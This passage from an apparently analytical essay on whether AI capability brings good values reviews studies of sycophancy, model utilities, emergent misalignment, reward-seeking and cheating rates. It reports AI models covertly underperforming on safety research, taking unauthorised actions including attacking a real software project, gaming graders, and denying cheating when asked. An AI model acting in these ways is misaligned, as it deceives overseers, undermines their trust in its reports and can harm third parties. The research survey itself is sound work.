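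Models' scores on ETHICS, a test of whether they recognise everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 82.2% with their general ability. American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams that test much the same skills, have a correlation of 81.5%, so ETHICS was almost another test of general ability.

On two tests of conduct, however, more capable models tended to score worse. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, and the correlation between capability and score was −66.8% for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers. The correlation was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful and power-seeking choices, although most models had similar scores on it.

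These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train for conduct. Part of the sycophancy may come from pretraining, because people in ordinary text often agree with each other. The correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) in base models, which have had no chat training. Chat training may also contribute, since people who rate answers tend to like being agreed with.

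The ETHICS result doesn't count against any version of the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about what agents want. The sycophancy result supports the practical version, at least for models of that period.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, nevertheless sees models' moral understanding as a reason to doubt that future AI will be disastrously misaligned. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, but when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives.

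This is a good reply to older stories in which an AI causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally, but a weaker one to the worry that an AI will understand what people meant and do something else. Thorstad also points out that many standard examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. None of those examples comes close to a willingness to disempower humanity. Most of the misconduct researchers have found in much more capable models doesn't come close either, but the models' understanding of ethics has not prevented it.

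### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences were consistent enough to form a utility function. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models to choose the outcome they preferred from pairs of these, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and treated the share of answers for each outcome as the probability that the model preferred it.

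They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

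The formula fitted more capable models better, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, like that of the agent who keeps paying to swap apples, pears and plums. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had one in less than 1%. More capable models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

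This supports Taylor's claim that intelligence tends to remove inconsistent preferences, but consistent preferences may still be bad. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. They were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future, which fits the argument for goal preservation. However, Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist such changes.

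The preferences of more capable models were also more alike, which on its face counts against the strongest reading of the practical version, that ability and values are unrelated. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training on much of the same text. Students who have learned more from the same textbook will also agree more, and they may share some of its mistakes. Comparing capable models trained on very different text would be a better test.

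The answers also may not reveal values at all. The models had to choose, so they could not rate two outcomes as equally good. None of GPT-4o's answers traded ten lives for one. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that rate by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to its choices about different numbers of people. Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of only 2.3 in b gives a rate of ten to one. The same model may also answer no if someone asks directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's.

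Another explanation is that the models were playing a consistent character. A good novelist could answer all 500 questions as one of her characters would, with fewer contradictions than a bad novelist. The models may therefore have become more consistent because they got better at predicting what such a character would say. However, Mazeika and colleagues could also read the utilities from the models' internal activity, increasingly well in larger models. This suggests that the preferences are more than an accident of wording, but it doesn't show that a model would act on them when something was at stake.

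Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, even in situations outside the training. Further training could therefore change the model's preferences, as the possibility version implies.

### When answers and actions disagree

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a large gap between what a model said and what it did. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's evaluations. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

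In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the situation. When researchers asked the model about the attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It still attacked, and it did so just as often after they told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

This model would probably have scored highly on a test of moral knowledge. Its conduct supports the practical version and resembles an amoralist's. But this was one model in an unusual situation, with some of its safeguards switched off. Newer Claude models attacked less often. Their outputs also stated more often that the situation was a test, so it is unclear whether their values had improved or they had become better at recognising tests.

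*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when presented as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

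The worse work coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Unlike in the British tests, moral concerns may have influenced what the model did here. Even if they did, the model was dishonest, because the people relying on its work could not tell that it was holding back. The case is therefore some evidence that moral concerns can affect what models do as well as what they say, but it doesn't show that greater ability brings good conduct. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

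### Changing values without removing ability

A more direct way to test whether values depend on ability is to change a model's values and see what happens to its ability. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked it a small set of open questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

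In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write it but did not become hostile. The hostility apparently depended on the kind of assistant the examples implied. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is likely to be malicious in other ways, and a good predictor of text would learn that connection.

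The hostile model kept most of GPT-4o's ability, even though a small amount of training had made its values much worse. This supports the possibility version, at least for systems of that level, and gives some support to the strong form, on which bad goals need not make an agent less efficient. If Railton were right that ethical sensitivity is part of general intelligence, we would expect a model that lost some of it to become noticeably worse at other things. However, the model still answered most questions normally, so the experiment didn't show what would happen if a model lost its ethical sensitivity completely.

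In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the damage varies so much from question to question. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They also found that the model's internal activity when reading a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

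The narrow training therefore seems to build on something the model had already learned. This fits Taylor's point that a mind can easily acquire goals that use concepts it already has. A model that can predict both villains and decent people needs only a little more training to behave like either. These experiments are evidence that a model's values are connected to each other, but not that its values are connected to its ability.

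### Training that raises ability

Reinforcement learning has made models much better at programming and mathematics, and it might also affect what they aim for. For example, it may produce *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (the program that scores a model's work) will reward. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one will do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

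In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what a grader rewards from what developers want by changing what models believed about each. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to raise its ability, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

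| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, the model's belief about the grader largely determined whether it kept its promise. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents were about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

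This is some of the best evidence for the practical version, because it largely avoids the problem that developers train for ability and good conduct together. Without safety training, the same process that made o3 more capable also made it more willing to side with the grader against its developers. Good conduct can also be misleading. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so someone who watched only those runs would not have seen a problem.

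The study followed only one training run, mostly on programming tasks, and its promise test compared only two versions. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke promises less often after reading them. The method also cannot show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Other research suggests how training could strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it says that the average level of a trait z changes by

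Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the reward, w̄ is its average and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and other answers 0.4, perhaps only because the flattering ones happen to be more detailed. The average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.05, so if training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that flatter the user rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

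In a simulation for the paper, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. A trait that never appeared could not spread, so training can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) develops a more general mathematical framework for how traits spread. It predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts during training. If they are all in one game, all 10,000 can reinforce tricks that work only in that game. If they are spread over 1,000 games, only about 10 can reinforce the tricks specific to each game,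 but all 10,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

This matters for superintelligence because variety also makes systems generally capable. Reward-seeking works in every environment, but so does doing what the user asked, as long as the grader checks exactly that. Reward-seeking does better only when graders make mistakes, which they do. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. How much training for ability damages a model's values therefore depends partly on how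 good the graders are.

### Whether failures point towards a goal

A paperclip maximiser would fail people in a consistent way, by always choosing more paperclips. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail like this or at random. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, because its average answer is 10, but its variance is 9. Both have the same total error, but only the first makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

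Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was true even among attempts at the same question, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

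The effect of ability was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence doubles from one third to two thirds.

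Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. If they are right, some standard arguments about superintelligence would be less relevant, because they assume an agent with a stable final goal. But that wouldn't show that more capable systems have good goals.

The conclusion also goes beyond most of the evidence. The tasks had clear correct answers, and a model with terrible values could answer a chemistry question correctly every time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cases in which developers reward the wrong thing. They worry that in those cases, bias from the faulty reward would dominate as models become more capable and other errors disappear. The o3 experiment appears to be such a case. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models'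 misconduct as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly directed at scoring well.

These results are consistent with the finding that more capable models state more coherent preferences. A person can have a clear ranking of holiday destinations and still make random mistakes when booking the flights.

### How often models cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without really doing the task. If greater ability brought good conduct, the most capable models should do it less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

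Some of the rates in this table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan's own page.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
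| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the first seven places. This is evidence against the practical version, since ability and good conduct seem to go together here. But both companies work hard to stop their models from cheating, so the ranking may mainly reflect that effort. A capable model is also better at finding ways to cheat, but it has less need to, because it can often do the task honestly. A low cheating rate could therefore mean that the tasks were easy for the model.

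On other tests, capable models cheat much more. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In a study of 22 models on 23 such tasks, described in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the models appeared to pass 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Strict instructions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and in four cases an instruction not to cheat had led to more cheating.

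Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Agents who had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier work).

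The models in each comparison had the same ability, so ability does not explain the difference in how often they cheated. It is therefore misleading to treat a model's cheating rate as a fixed measure of its values. The rate depends on the situation, and a change in the situation can reverse the ranking of two models.

OpenAI's recent models show how hard it is to separate the effect of ability on behaviour from the effect of the developer's efforts. Højmark and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests were different, so the results can't be compared directly. Even if the improvement is real, it came after OpenAI had a strong reason to reduce cheating. To find out how much ability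 contributed, researchers would need to compare models that differ in ability but had the same training in how to behave.
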